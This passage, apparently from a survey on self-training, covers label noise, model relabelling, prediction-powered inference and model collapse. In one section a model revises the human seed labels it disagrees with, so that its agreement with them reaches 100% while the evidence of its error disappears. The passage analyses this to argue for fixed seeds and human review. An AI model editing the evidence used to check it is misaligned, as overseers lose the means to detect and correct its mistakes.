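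Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every error exactly under certain conditions, one of which is that labelling errors depend only on the true class. Errors that depend on the kind of problem break this assumption, as they do for the corruption matrix. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised, so a flag is better treated as a reason to recheck the label than as proof that it is wrong.

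The models that check the seed labels should train only on those labels. If they also trained on the 9,000 self-labels, they would learn to favour "sound" for careless averages, as a student model does when all labels have equal weight. The check would then start to produce evidence against the examiners' correct marks.

### Separating labels by their loss

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, use the tendency of networks to learn correctly labelled examples before they fit wrong labels. After a short period of ordinary training, wrong labels tend to have higher losses. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and calculates w, the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss group. If w is at least 0.5, the new target is

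w × given label + (1 − w) × network's prediction,

which the method then sharpens towards the more likely class. If w is below 0.5, the method discards the label and uses the average prediction of two networks instead.

This method replaces Reed and colleagues' fixed weight β with a separate weight for each example. With two classes, mixing a human label with the networks' predictions can never reverse a label the method keeps, because the human label gets at least half the weight. So a human label can change only if the method first discards it, after which the label depends only on the networks' predictions.

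Each network sorts the data for the other, because a network that sorted its own data would keep low losses on any wrong labels it had already learned. Li and colleagues rely on different random starts and training orders to make the two networks err differently. This may filter out accidental errors, but the results on correlated judges suggest it won't filter out many systematic ones.

Using loss to identify wrong labels also depends on timing. When wrong labels followed a regular pattern, the network quickly learned them too, and most losses fell close to zero. Li and colleagues added a penalty on confident predictions to keep the losses of correct and wrong labels apart. A network that has memorised its seed labels, as Lee's did, would give them all a low loss whether they were right or wrong. A high loss is ambiguous too, since a correct label on an unusual solution may also have one.

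### Relabelling a corpus with a frontier model

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that some long-trusted human labels need revision. They revised both a test set and a training set for the task Yarowsky studied, choosing the meaning of a word in context.

For the test set, eight variants of GPT-5.5 labelled 4,917 words that earlier researchers had already corrected. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the 363 existing labels that at least six variants disagreed with. They changed 211, kept 96 and removed the other 56 because those words had no defensible answer.

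These results also illustrate the danger of counting correlated votes as if they were independent. If the eight variants had independent errors at a rate of 20% and the existing labels had a 5% error rate, a label outvoted six to two would have at most a 7% chance of being right. But the lexicographers upheld 31% of the labels on which they reached a decision, though the comparison is rough because most words have more than two possible meanings. In one case, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all took "negotiation" in "a 180-page negotiation text" to mean a discussion, but all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

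The training set was SemCor, a collection of texts with 226,036 words labelled by meaning. GPT-5.5 relabelled all of it for $866, and the open model Gemma 4 31B separately relabelled all of it for $155. For each word, the models saw the surrounding sentences and the possible meanings with definitions, synonyms and examples. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human label on 21.3% of the words and Gemma on 21.9%, with the most disagreement on verbs.

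Philippov and colleagues then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing their design or training settings. They tested the retrained systems on two sets of human labels that the relabelling had not changed. The second set is a corrected version of most of the first.

| System | Training labels | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | Human | 77.7% | 77.2% |
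| BEM | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| BEM | Gemma | 79.8% | 82.9% |
| ESCHER | Human | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| ESCHER | GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| ESCHER | Gemma | 81.6% | 83.5% |
| ConSeC | Human | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| ConSeC | GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| ConSeC | Gemma | 84.1% | 87.5% |

No lexicographer checked the new SemCor labels, so the evidence for them is indirect. The strongest evidence is that systems trained on labels that differed from the old human ones in a fifth of cases agreed better with other human labels. A check for whether the models had simply favored the most common meaning found that they chose it less often than the human annotators had, in 68.1% of cases compared with 73.7%. With GPT-5.5's labels, accuracy on words used in a less common meaning rose by 11.7 to 17.6 percentage points, while accuracy on words used in their first-listed meaning fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

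This shows that the new labels were better for training overall, but not that 21% of the old ones were wrong. Many disputes involve meanings that experts can't reliably tell apart. On the 363 difficult test words, all three lexicographers agreed only 35.5% of the time. The similar disagreement rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemma are weaker evidence than they seem because frontier models share biases, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge.

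The study also differs from self-training because much stronger outside models did the relabelling, and the three older systems had no part in it. A model that revises its own seed labels is both the source of the new labels and the student trained on them.

### When a model edits the evidence against it

Suppose the marking model now calls every careless average "sound" and marks everything else correctly. It disagrees with the examiners on 230 of the 1,000 seeds: the 190 careless averages they marked correctly and 40 other solutions they marked wrongly. If the model may change every seed it disputes, the result is:

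| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct seed labels | 95% | 80% |
| Model's agreement with the seeds | 77% | 100% |
| Model's true accuracy on these solutions | 80% | 80% |

The model has corrected 40 labels and introduced 190 new errors, and the seeds no longer contain evidence of its mistake. A corruption matrix estimated from the seeds would show no model errors, and giving each seed label more weight would now reinforce the mistake.

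In *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, Abney (2004) makes the original manual labels "indelible". In each round, his version of the algorithm can relabel only the other examples, whereas Yarowsky's could also overrule the manual labels.

Abney's analysis shows why some labels must stay fixed. He proves that each round of a modified version of the algorithm reduces the total mismatch between the current labels and the model's predictions, until no further local improvement is possible. This mismatch measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the model could also change the seeds, it could reduce the mismatch to zero by labelling every solution "sound" and always predicting "sound". Keeping seeds of both classes fixed prevents this, but also preserves every wrong seed.

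### Safeguards for revising seeds

A model can propose label changes and leave the decision to people. Suppose a second examiner, who sees neither the first mark nor the model's, reviews the 230 disputed seeds and also errs 5% of the time. If the second mark replaces the first whenever they differ, about 38 of the 40 wrong marks become right and about 10 of the 190 correct ones become wrong. The total number of wrong marks falls from 50 to about 22. If a third examiner settles the cases where the first two differ, the total falls to about 14.

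These figures assume that the examiners err independently. The lexicographers in Philippov and colleagues' study saw neither the existing label nor one another's choices, and a label changed only if at least two of them chose the same new meaning. But the review screen highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or the models had favoured, without naming the source, which may have influenced some choices.

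Reviewing only disputed seeds misses errors that the examiners and the model share. In the example, the ten careless averages that the examiners marked "sound" never come up for review. Finding such errors also requires reviewing a random sample of undisputed seeds, which Philippov and colleagues did not have but plan to collect.

The revised SemCor keeps each word's original label beside the new one, along with the model and prompt that produced the change. In self-training, a record like this lets developers undo a bad revision and keep measuring the model against the original labels. In the example, agreement with those labels would still be 77%. The record should also show which model cast each vote, so that a student model repeating its teacher's label doesn't count as new evidence. Each proposed change can then start from the original human label and its full 19-to-1 odds, even if an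 earlier round overturned that label.

If examiners are wrong 5% of the time, about 50 of the 1,000 seeds should need correction, including about 10 of the 200 careless averages. A model that disagrees with the examiners on 230 seeds, 190 of them careless averages, is more likely to have a systematic error than to have found that many mistakes. A limit on changes to each kind of problem would stop such a revision and send it to an examiner. A limit per round is not enough, because a model allowed to change ten careless averages per round could still overturn all 190 correct marks in 19 rounds. The total number of changes from the original labels also needs a limit, which only people should be able to raise.

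## Subtracting the self-labels' measured bias

Limits on revision prevent a model from erasing the evidence of its mistakes. People can also use that evidence to correct totals without changing any labels, by subtracting the model's measured bias on the seeds.

### Correcting an average

Suppose examiners mark 100 solutions from a new exam and find 31% of them sound. The model marks 41% of the same solutions "sound", and 40% of 10,000 others that no examiner has seen. Pooling all the labels gives (31 + 4,000)/10,100, or 39.9%, because the examiners supplied only about one label in a hundred. But on the shared solutions the model's figure is 10 points too high, and subtracting this bias gives

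40 − (41 − 31) = 30%.

We can also write the same sum as 31 + (40 − 41), the examiners' figure plus a small adjustment. The model marks a slightly smaller share of the 10,000 solutions "sound" than of the 100, which suggests that the 100 were slightly better than usual. This calculation uses the model's labels only to compare the two sets, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a tuning weight λ on the adjustment:

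estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄_new − f̄_seed).

Ȳ is the average human label on the n seeds, f̄_seed is the average self-label on the same seeds, and f̄_new is the average self-label on the m other items. Survey statisticians have used an equivalent estimator since the 1970s, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Lunch*.

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the model and uses the human average alone. With λ = 1, it makes the full adjustment. If the seeds are a random sample and the model had no access to their labels, f̄_new and f̄_seed have the same expected value. The adjustment then averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The choice of λ affects only the variance, which is

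(1/n) [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²(1 + n/m) Var(f)].

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value,

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/m) Var(f)),

and with this λ the variance is (Var(Y)/n)(1 − ρ²/(1 + n/m)), where ρ is the correlation between human labels and self-labels. In the example, suppose the examiners agree with 27 of the model's 41 "sound" marks, and the model misses the other 4 sound solutions. Then ρ is 0.63 and λ* is about 0.6.

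| Method | Estimate | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 39.9% | 0.5 points |
| λ = 0 | 31.0% | 4.6 points |
| λ = 1 | 30.0% | 4.2 points |
| λ = 0.6 | 30.4% | 3.6 points |

Pooled estimates cluster tightly around a value about 10 points too high. With the best λ, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 165 human labels alone, so the 10,000 self-labels add about as much precision as 65 more human labels would.

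Giving a poor model's predictions full weight (λ = 1) can produce a higher variance than using human labels alone. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' simulations, the predictions were the true values plus noise with twice the standard deviation of those values. With plenty of unlabelled data, compared with human labels alone, λ = 1 quadruples the variance, while the best λ, 0.2, lowers it by a fifth.

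Correction can also give a smaller error than the best seed share. With 1,000 seeds, 9,000 self-labels and a bias of five points, the best w in the earlier formula was 0.91, which gives a typical error of 1.51 points, only slightly below the 1.58 from the seeds alone. If 20% of the self-labels are wrong, correction lowers the error to 1.30. Correction also measures the bias, which must be known in advance to use the seed-share formula.

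### Tuning λ on few labels

In practice, the covariance in λ* has to be estimated from the seeds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a tuned λ never does worse than human labels alone, but only in the limit of many labels. Mani and colleagues show that with few labels, tuning helps only if the correlation ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), assuming normally distributed labels and unlimited unlabelled data. If each half of the seeds sets λ for the other half, ρ must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2).

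| Seeds | Correlation needed, same seeds used twice | Correlation needed, split seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With split seeds, tuning on useless self-labels raises the variance modestly, by 11% at n = 20 and 2% at n = 100. But the formulas can underestimate how many seeds tuning needs to help on real data. For predictions from the protein model AlphaFold, whose correlation with the true labels was 0.81, tuning should help from 4 seeds without splitting and 8 with it. In the experiment, it took about 10 seeds without splitting and 20 with it.

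Using the same seeds to set λ and compute the average introduces a small bias. It also makes the usual confidence intervals narrower than those from human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. With 20 seeds on the AlphaFold data, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than with split seeds or human labels alone.

In the marking example, 100 seeds and a correlation of 0.63 are easily enough to tune λ. Tuning a separate λ for careless averages would be riskier because all of these solutions are faulty, so the correct labels don't vary and the model's labels can't correlate with them. With very few seeds, it may be safer to choose λ in advance, since any fixed value leaves the estimate unbiased.

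### The doubly robust loss

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training loss. Let A_all be the average loss on the self-labels of all n + m items, including the seeds. Let B_seed be the average loss on the seeds with their self-labels and A_seed, as before, the average loss on the seeds with their human labels. The ordinary pooled loss is then

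L = A_all − (n/(n + m)) (B_seed − A_seed),

and the doubly robust loss is

L_DR = A_all − (B_seed − A_seed).

Subtracting the full measured bias changes only its coefficient in the ordinary loss, from n/(n + m) to 1. With n = 1,000 seeds and m = 9,000 self-labels, the ordinary loss subtracts only a tenth of the measured bias. That fraction stays the same if both sets grow tenfold, and it shrinks if only the self-labels grow. Raising the weight on each seed label helps only partly, because when seeds carry a share w of the total weight, the loss removes only a share w of the bias on average.

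In training, a loss is biased if its gradient isn't zero at the best possible parameters, because training then moves even a perfect student away from them. Zhu and colleagues prove that the doubly robust gradient at that point shrinks towards zero as the data grow, in proportion to 1/√n in general and to 1/√(n + m) if every self-label is right. They also show that the ordinary gradient there can stay above a fixed size however much data there is.

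In the marking task, the model labelled 60% of careless averages "sound" and the examiners 5%, so subtracting the measured bias brought the model's rate down to 5%. A student that treats these solutions alike learns the same 5% rate from the doubly robust loss, compared with 54.5% from pooling. As with weights learned from gradients, nobody has to define this kind of solution in advance, but the seeds must include some examples of it and the student must be able to recognise them.

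*DeDPO* (2026), which trains image generators on preference labels with a loss of this kind, shows what it does to individual examples. An unlabelled example keeps its self-label f as the target. A seed with human label y gets the target

f + ((n + m)/n)(y − f).

With 1,000 seeds and 9,000 self-labels, the multiplier is 10. If the model marks a seed "sound" (1) and the examiner marks it "faulty" (0), the target is therefore −9. This offsets nine similar solutions that the model also wrongly marked "sound" and the examiner did not label, so the average target for all ten is zero.

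But a probability can't reach −9, so a network that can recognise this particular seed will keep lowering the seed's score without reaching the target. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on the doubly robust loss could be unstable. In their image experiments, they multiplied the correction by a factor that rose steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

In a test on 120,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, a small vision transformer gained 5.5 percentage points over pooling with 20% of the images labelled by people and 5.3 points with 80%. With only 100 images per class and longer training, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6. The driving experiment trained networks to detect cars, pedestrians and other objects in laser scans. Its scores are average precision:

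| Share of labels used | Seeds only | Pooling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 1/16 | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| 1/4 | 25.7% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The correction helped when labels were scarce and hurt slightly when they were more plentiful. The driving experiment applied it only in the last pass through the data. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about self-training with today's pretrained models. The re-tests of FixMatch showed that an older method's advantage may not hold with such models.

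### Representative seeds and a labeller that has not seen them

The correction assumes that the seeds come from the same distribution as the unlabelled data. Extra seeds from a suspected weak spot break this assumption. When careless averages make up a fifth of the solutions, the model overstates the share of sound solutions by 12 points. If careless averages made up half of the seeds, the measured bias would be 30 points, and the correction would subtract 18 points too many.

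Reweighting the seeds to match each kind's true share fixes this. Careless averages get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and other solutions get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which brings the measured bias back to 12 points. The weighted loss is doubly robust, meaning that its expected value is correct if either the weights are right or the self-labels are right on average for every input.

The labeller must also not have been fitted to the seeds. If the model in the exam example had memorised the examiners' 100 marks, it would mark 31% of those solutions "sound" and its measured bias would be zero. The corrected estimate would be 31 + (40 − 31), or 40%, which is the model's own figure. Tuning λ would not prevent this. Because the model would seem to agree perfectly with the examiners, the tuned λ would be about 0.9 and the estimate about 39%.

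*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the assumption of an independent labeller as often unrealistic. The simplest solution is to train the labeller on some of the seeds and measure its bias on the rest, but then each seed serves only one purpose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use *cross-fitting* so that every seed contributes to both training and measurement. As in confident learning, they divide the seeds into folds and test each fold with a model trained only on the others. They then average the models' predictions on the unlabelled items and subtract the average bias. Seeds can still influence the models tested on them, for example if someone uses all the seeds to choose the training settings before dividing them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the usual formula for the precision of the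 result also assumes that the models make nearly the same predictions.

### What breaks in a loop

Self-training makes this separation hard to maintain. The doubly robust loss trains the student on the seeds, and the student becomes the next teacher. By the second round, the teacher has therefore been trained on the same seeds used to measure its bias.

Cross-fitting within each round doesn't solve this. Even if a model doesn't train on a fold directly, it trains on self-labels from a teacher that did, so information about the fold still reaches it. Keeping a fold independent requires a separate chain of teachers and students that never uses that fold. Once the chain trains on a correction measured with the fold, the fold is no longer independent.

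Using new seeds in every round would avoid the problem, but it would make the measured bias less precise. Splitting 1,000 seeds across ten rounds would leave 100 for each. In the exam example, the typical error in the measured bias would be about 4 points with 100 seeds, compared with 1.3 points with all 1,000.

Errors can also carry over from one round to the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study systems in which the current model influences the data that the next one learns from. With a single parameter, their result has the form

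V_(t+1) = g²V_t + S,

where V_t is the variance of the estimate after t rounds and S is the variance that a new round's sample adds. The factor g measures how strongly a change in one model shifts the next. Over many rounds, the variance approaches S/(1 − g²) if g is below 1.

In a simulated lending market, the lender's model influenced which borrowers applied, and g was about 0.57. The formula gives a variance about 49% larger than S. Intervals based only on the current round's data contained the intended value 88.8% of the time instead of 95%. Intervals that also accounted for the inherited error contained it 94.7% of the time.

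In an experiment with a language model, a small program learned to send each question to either a fast or a slow answering mode. Each training label was the mode that produced the best of five answers. Because g was only about 0.07, both kinds of interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time. Inherited sampling error therefore matters mainly when feedback is strong.

Gao and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to such loops and tune λ in every round. But they keep the labeller fixed and assume new human labels each time. Their guarantees therefore don't cover ordinary self-training, where the labeller changes every round and the seeds stay the same.

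### A labelling bias that follows the input

A language model's bias can vary with the wording of the examples it labels, so it matters where people measure it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with crowd raters' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models they tested had this bias.

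Haiku's errors are systematic and create a false pattern. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points under the raters' labels. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to the third person in a sample of the discussions, two-thirds of the distortion disappeared.

Subtracting one overall bias would not help. Haiku flags 22% of the comments and the raters about 8%, but lowering Haiku's rate by the same amount at every level leaves the slope at 0.93. Haiku flags 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones, and a standard correction for error rates makes the slope worse by dividing it by the difference, 0.46, which raises it to 2.02. Like a single corruption matrix, this correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of input.

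High overall agreement doesn't rule out such a distortion either. Yue and Vance calculate that labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, which is very high agreement after allowing for chance, could yield any slope from −1.30 to +1.65.

Their own method applies the subtraction to the slope itself. It predicts the human label of every comment and corrects the predictions with human labels for a sample. Comments that affect the slope most, or whose labels are hardest to predict, are more likely to be sampled. Dividing each correction by the comment's chance of being sampled keeps the estimate unbiased, even with a labeller designed to mislead.

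With 1,000 human labels, the typical margin of error was 0.54 points, small enough to rule out Haiku's rising slope. With 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16 points, still too large to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no change. Removing a large bias may therefore take far fewer labels than establishing a small effect.

### Errors that the human labels share

All of these corrections measure the model's error relative to the human labels. If the examiners also marked 60% of careless averages "sound", the measured bias on those solutions would be zero, so the correction would leave the model's mistake in place. The correction can also make good labels worse. If a better model marked 2% of careless averages "sound" and the examiners marked 5%, the full correction would raise the estimate from 2% to 5%.

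Changing λ doesn't help. λ controls how much the model is used, but the expected result equals the human average for every fixed λ, so any error the examiners make consistently becomes part of the target.

The toxicity labels show how much that target can depend on how labels are collected. The original raters saw each reply alone and called 7.2% of a set of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. A correction based on either group's labels would reproduce that group's figure, and collecting more labels in the same way would only estimate it more precisely.

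## What a fixed weight does over many rounds

In repeated self-training, each model's errors enter the labels that train the next model, so a bias too small to matter in one round can build up. How far it builds up depends mainly on the seed share w.

### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose the examiners' marks put the share of sound solutions at h, and the current model puts it at b. Each time the model labels new solutions, the figure shifts by a small amount δ, the *self-bias*, for example because the model passes a few more faulty solutions that read well. The student learns the weighted average of the two sources:

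b_new = wh + (1 − w)(b + δ).

The figure stops moving when b_new equals b, which happens at

b = h + δ(1 − w)/w.

Since w = rn/(rn + m), the factor (1 − w)/w equals m/(rn), the number of self-labels per seed label after weighting. The table shows the error in percentage points for a loop that starts with no error and has a self-bias of one point per round.

| Seed share w | After 5 rounds | After 50 rounds | Lasting error |
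|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 4.7 | 31 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

A real share cannot pass 100%, so "no limit" means the drift continues until something outside the formula stops it. After five rounds, a seed share of 0.02 looks almost the same as no seeds, and not much worse than 0.1. Most published experiments run for about that long, so they give little evidence of where a loop will settle.

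Pooling 1,000 seeds with 9,000 self-labels gives w = 0.1 and a lasting error of 9 points. If the model labels 49,000 solutions, the lasting error rises to 49 points, even though the seeds and the self-bias are the same. Counting each seed 49 times would reduce it to 1 point. To keep the lasting error at or below E, w has to be at least δ/(E + δ), which is one third when E is 2 points.

The first teacher's errors matter much less in the long run because each round multiplies them by 1 − w. At w = 0.1, about half of a starting error is left after seven rounds. The self-bias lasts because every round adds it again.

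Errors in the seeds last too, whatever w is, because they are part of h.

The drift on a given kind of solution depends on the seed share within that kind. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 seeds are for solutions that average two rates, against 1,800 of the 9,000 self-labels. At r = 9 the overall seed share is 0.5, but for these solutions m/(rn) is 1,800/90, and the lasting error is 20 points. If there are no such seeds, w is zero for these solutions, and nothing limits the drift unless the student generalises from the examiners' marks on other solutions.

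Assuming a constant δ is also optimistic. A model that passes some careless averages may pass more in the next round, as in the earlier example where the student took the error rate from 60% to 100%. If each round also adds 5% of the current error, the lasting error at w = 0.1 rises from 9 points to 16. If each round adds 10%, the lasting error at w = 0.1 is 90 points, while at w = 0.5 it rises only from 1 point to 1.1.

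### Semantic drift and periodic correction

Programs that extract facts from text drifted in this way long before today's language models. Such a program starts with a few seed words for a category, such as names of cities, collects the phrases that surround them, uses those phrases to find new words, and repeats. One wrong word brings in wrong phrases, which bring in more wrong words, until the category means something else. Researchers call this *semantic drift*. In a well-known case, NELL's category for baked goods drifted to computer files. A seed list of cakes and biscuits has little influence on phrases about deleting files, so the local seed share there is close to zero.

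NELL's team dealt with this by correcting the program every two weeks. Suppose, in the recursion, that the seeds have no influence, the error grows by one point per round, and people remove half of it every tenth round. The error then moves between 10 and 20 points. A constant seed share of 0.05 would give a similar error, 19 points. But people who read the program's output can add labels where the error is. Correcting "Internet cookies" adds a seed where the original seeds had no influence, which raising the weight on cakes and biscuits would not do.

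### Random error with new human labels every round

A loop can also degrade without any self-bias, because each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output. If a model estimates the share of sound solutions from 100 labels that the previous model drew at random from its own probabilities, the estimate will be off by a few percentage points. The next model starts from that wrong figure and adds its own error, so the errors accumulate as a random walk. Rare cases also disappear, since a case missing from one sample is unlikely to return in the next. This progressive loss of information about the true data is called *model collapse*.

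He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how much weight real data should have when people supply new real data in every round. Each model trains on n new real items with a total weight of w and on m items from the previous model with a total weight of 1 − w. Let k = n/m, let V_t be the expected squared error after t rounds, and let V_real be the error of a model trained on n real items alone. Then

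V_t = (1 − w)² V_(t−1) + [w² + (1 − w)² k] V_real.

The first term is inherited error. The bracket adds the chance error of the new real sample and that of the new synthetic one. Over many rounds the error approaches C × V_real, where

C = (w² + (1 − w)² k) / (2w − w²),

and C is smallest at

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

At this weight, C equals w, and each real item counts 1/w times as much as a synthetic one. The table gives errors as multiples of V_real.

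| Real items per synthetic item, k | Best w | Per-item weight r | Error at best w | Pooled w | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight is the reciprocal of the golden ratio (about 0.618), and pooling raises the error only slightly. With ten synthetic items per real one, pooling nearly doubles the error. The formula is exact for the mean of a normal distribution, and He and colleagues show that it also holds for linear, logistic and Poisson regression when samples are large. In their simulations with equal amounts of each, the error was lowest at a weight of about 0.62 for every model they tried.

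All the errors in the table are below 1, so the synthetic data helps. It helps because the previous model learned from earlier rounds' real data, and its output passes on some of that information. The synthetic data helps as long as w exceeds k/(k + 2), which is always true of pooling. When estimating the spread of the data, however, the error grows without limit if w is below roughly 1/m, so with 100 synthetic items per round, the real data needs at least about 1% of the weight.

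These weights are meant for cases where the old real data is gone, for example because a privacy law required its deletion, but examiners can usually keep their marks. Pooling ten rounds of marks would give an error of 0.1 × V_real, lower than the 0.27 × V_real for the best constant weight at k = 0.1.

The formula also assumes that the model adds no bias of its own. Suppose the examiners mark 1,000 new solutions in each round and the model labels 9,000 by drawing from its probabilities. Adding the squared lasting error from the bias recursion to the chance error gives these typical errors, in percentage points:

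| Seed share w | No self-bias | Self-bias of 1 point per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (pooling) | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.28 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 (human labels only) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The best seed share is 0.28 without self-bias and about 0.65 with a one-point self-bias. For a single round with the same bias, the earlier formula gives a best share of only 0.34. A weight tuned on one round is therefore likely to be too low for a long loop.

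In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026) studied linear regression with more features than examples, which is closer to how large neural networks are trained. In each round, every example gets a new real label and a new label from the previous model. When the model matches the training labels exactly using the smallest possible coefficients, the best weight on real data is again 0.618. With ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, the best weight lies between 0.5 and 1 in the cases they could solve, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows.

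The penalty works like a self-bias, because each new model shrinks the previous model's predictions a little further. In the formula Garg and colleagues derive, the systematic error after many rounds equals that of a single fit with a penalty of λ/w, so at w = 0.1 the loop ends up as biased as a model with ten times the intended penalty.

### Synthetic labels that follow the wrong rule

So far the previous model's labels have been wrong only because that model had limited data or shifted a little each time. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when the synthetic labels follow a different rule from the real ones. In linear regression with few features relative to the number of examples, if a share w of the pooled training data is real, the test error is about

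σ²d/N + (1 − w)²c².

Here d is the number of features, N is the total number of examples, σ² is the noise in the labels, and c² measures how far apart the two rules are. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The second term is 1% of c² with 90% real data and 81% of c² with 10% real data.

Dohmatob and colleagues show that any fixed positive weight on the synthetic part leaves some of this floor, and that the best weight approaches zero as the data grows. Likewise, in the single-round formula with a fixed bias b, the best w approaches 1 as the number of seeds increases, because chance error becomes negligible and only the bias remains. This is an argument against keeping the seed share fixed while the seed set grows.

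They found the same pattern in neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a mixture of true labels and another network's labels. As the share of synthetic labels rose, extra data helped less, and eventually the error levelled off. The effect was stronger in wider networks. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data, though those stories were of good quality and the error had not yet levelled off.

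The floor comes from using a synthetic source that never changes. If each newly trained model replaces the old source, the mismatch shrinks by a factor of 1 − w per round, as any starting error does, and the theory predicts that the floor disappears. But in the experiments, this scheme did worse than training on only the real part of the data.

### Why reusing the same seeds adds no information

Most self-training loops reuse one set of seeds in every round, so the seeds' chance errors recur too. If the share of sound solutions among 1,000 seeds happens to be 2 percentage points too high, drawing a new sample each round would average the error out. Reusing the same sample repeats the error, which then passes through the loop in full, like a systematic error by the examiners.

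Garg and colleagues' second result shows the cost. When the loop reuses the original real labels, the part of the error that comes from noise settles at

1/(w(2 − w))

times its value in the first fit. This is 1.33 at w = 0.5 and 5.3 at w = 0.1. It is lowest at w = 1, which means ignoring the synthetic labels altogether. (Their loop has one synthetic label per real one. With nine, the same reasoning gives an increase of 47% at w = 0.1, because a larger synthetic sample is less noisy.)

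Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove a more general version. Suppose a second data set depends on the truth only through the first, and the way it was generated is known. If the loss is convex, then for any model trained on the second set, some method that uses only the first set does at least as well. The proof averages that model over all the synthetic data sets that could have been generated from the original data. This average depends only on the original data, and averaging cannot raise the expected loss.

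Keeping every old data set does not get around the theorem, but it does limit the damage. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, compare two loops. If each round discards all earlier data, the squared error of the G-th model is about G times that of the first. If each round adds a new synthetic batch to everything before it, the G-th batch makes up only 1/G of the data and adds only 1/G² of a batch's chance error. The total is then at most

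1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.645 times the error of the first model. A larger team that included both of them had already proved this for linear regression, and Dey and Donoho extended it to a large family of statistical models.

The bound is surprising because the real data's share falls towards zero. However, the bound covers only random error. With a self-bias of δ, the G-th batch moves the average by δ/G, so the total bias is δ(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit. A bias of one point per round would add up to 1.9 points by the tenth model and 4.2 by the hundredth. Training only on the latest labels would bring those totals to 9 and 99 points, while a constant seed share of 0.5 would keep the total from exceeding 1 point.

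New human labels do remove the ceiling. In a simple model of next-word prediction, Bakshi and Chakraborty show that the error falls to zero, even without weighting, if the data sets keep growing and a fixed share of each round's data is new and real. If the data sets stay the same size and 10% of each is new real data, the error settles at about 5.3 times that of a model trained on the same amount of entirely real data.

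Self-training may still help despite the theorem, for two reasons. First, only the labels are synthetic. The unlabelled solutions are real and, as the graph methods assume, contain information about which kinds of solution exist and which resemble each other. Second, the theorem compares the loop with the best possible use of the seeds, and the first model rarely uses them that well. It may have fitted a lot of noise, which later rounds can remove.

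### Denoising, forgetting and when to stop

In the linear model that Wu and colleagues solved, only the first fit uses the seeds, so w is zero afterwards. In each later round, the student trains on new inputs labeled with the previous model's exact predictions. Because there are more features than examples, the inputs cover only some of the directions in feature space, and the student keeps only the part of its teacher that lies along those directions.

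Noise from the first fit is spread over all directions, so with twice as many features as examples, the student loses about half of it. The true signal in their model lies along one direction in which the inputs vary strongly. Nearly every sample covers that direction well, so the student keeps most of the signal.

The figures below come from their formulas, with twice as many features as examples, a signal strength s of 25, and label noise whose variance is a fifth of the signal's. Errors are percentages of the error of a model that has learned nothing.

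| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgotten signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
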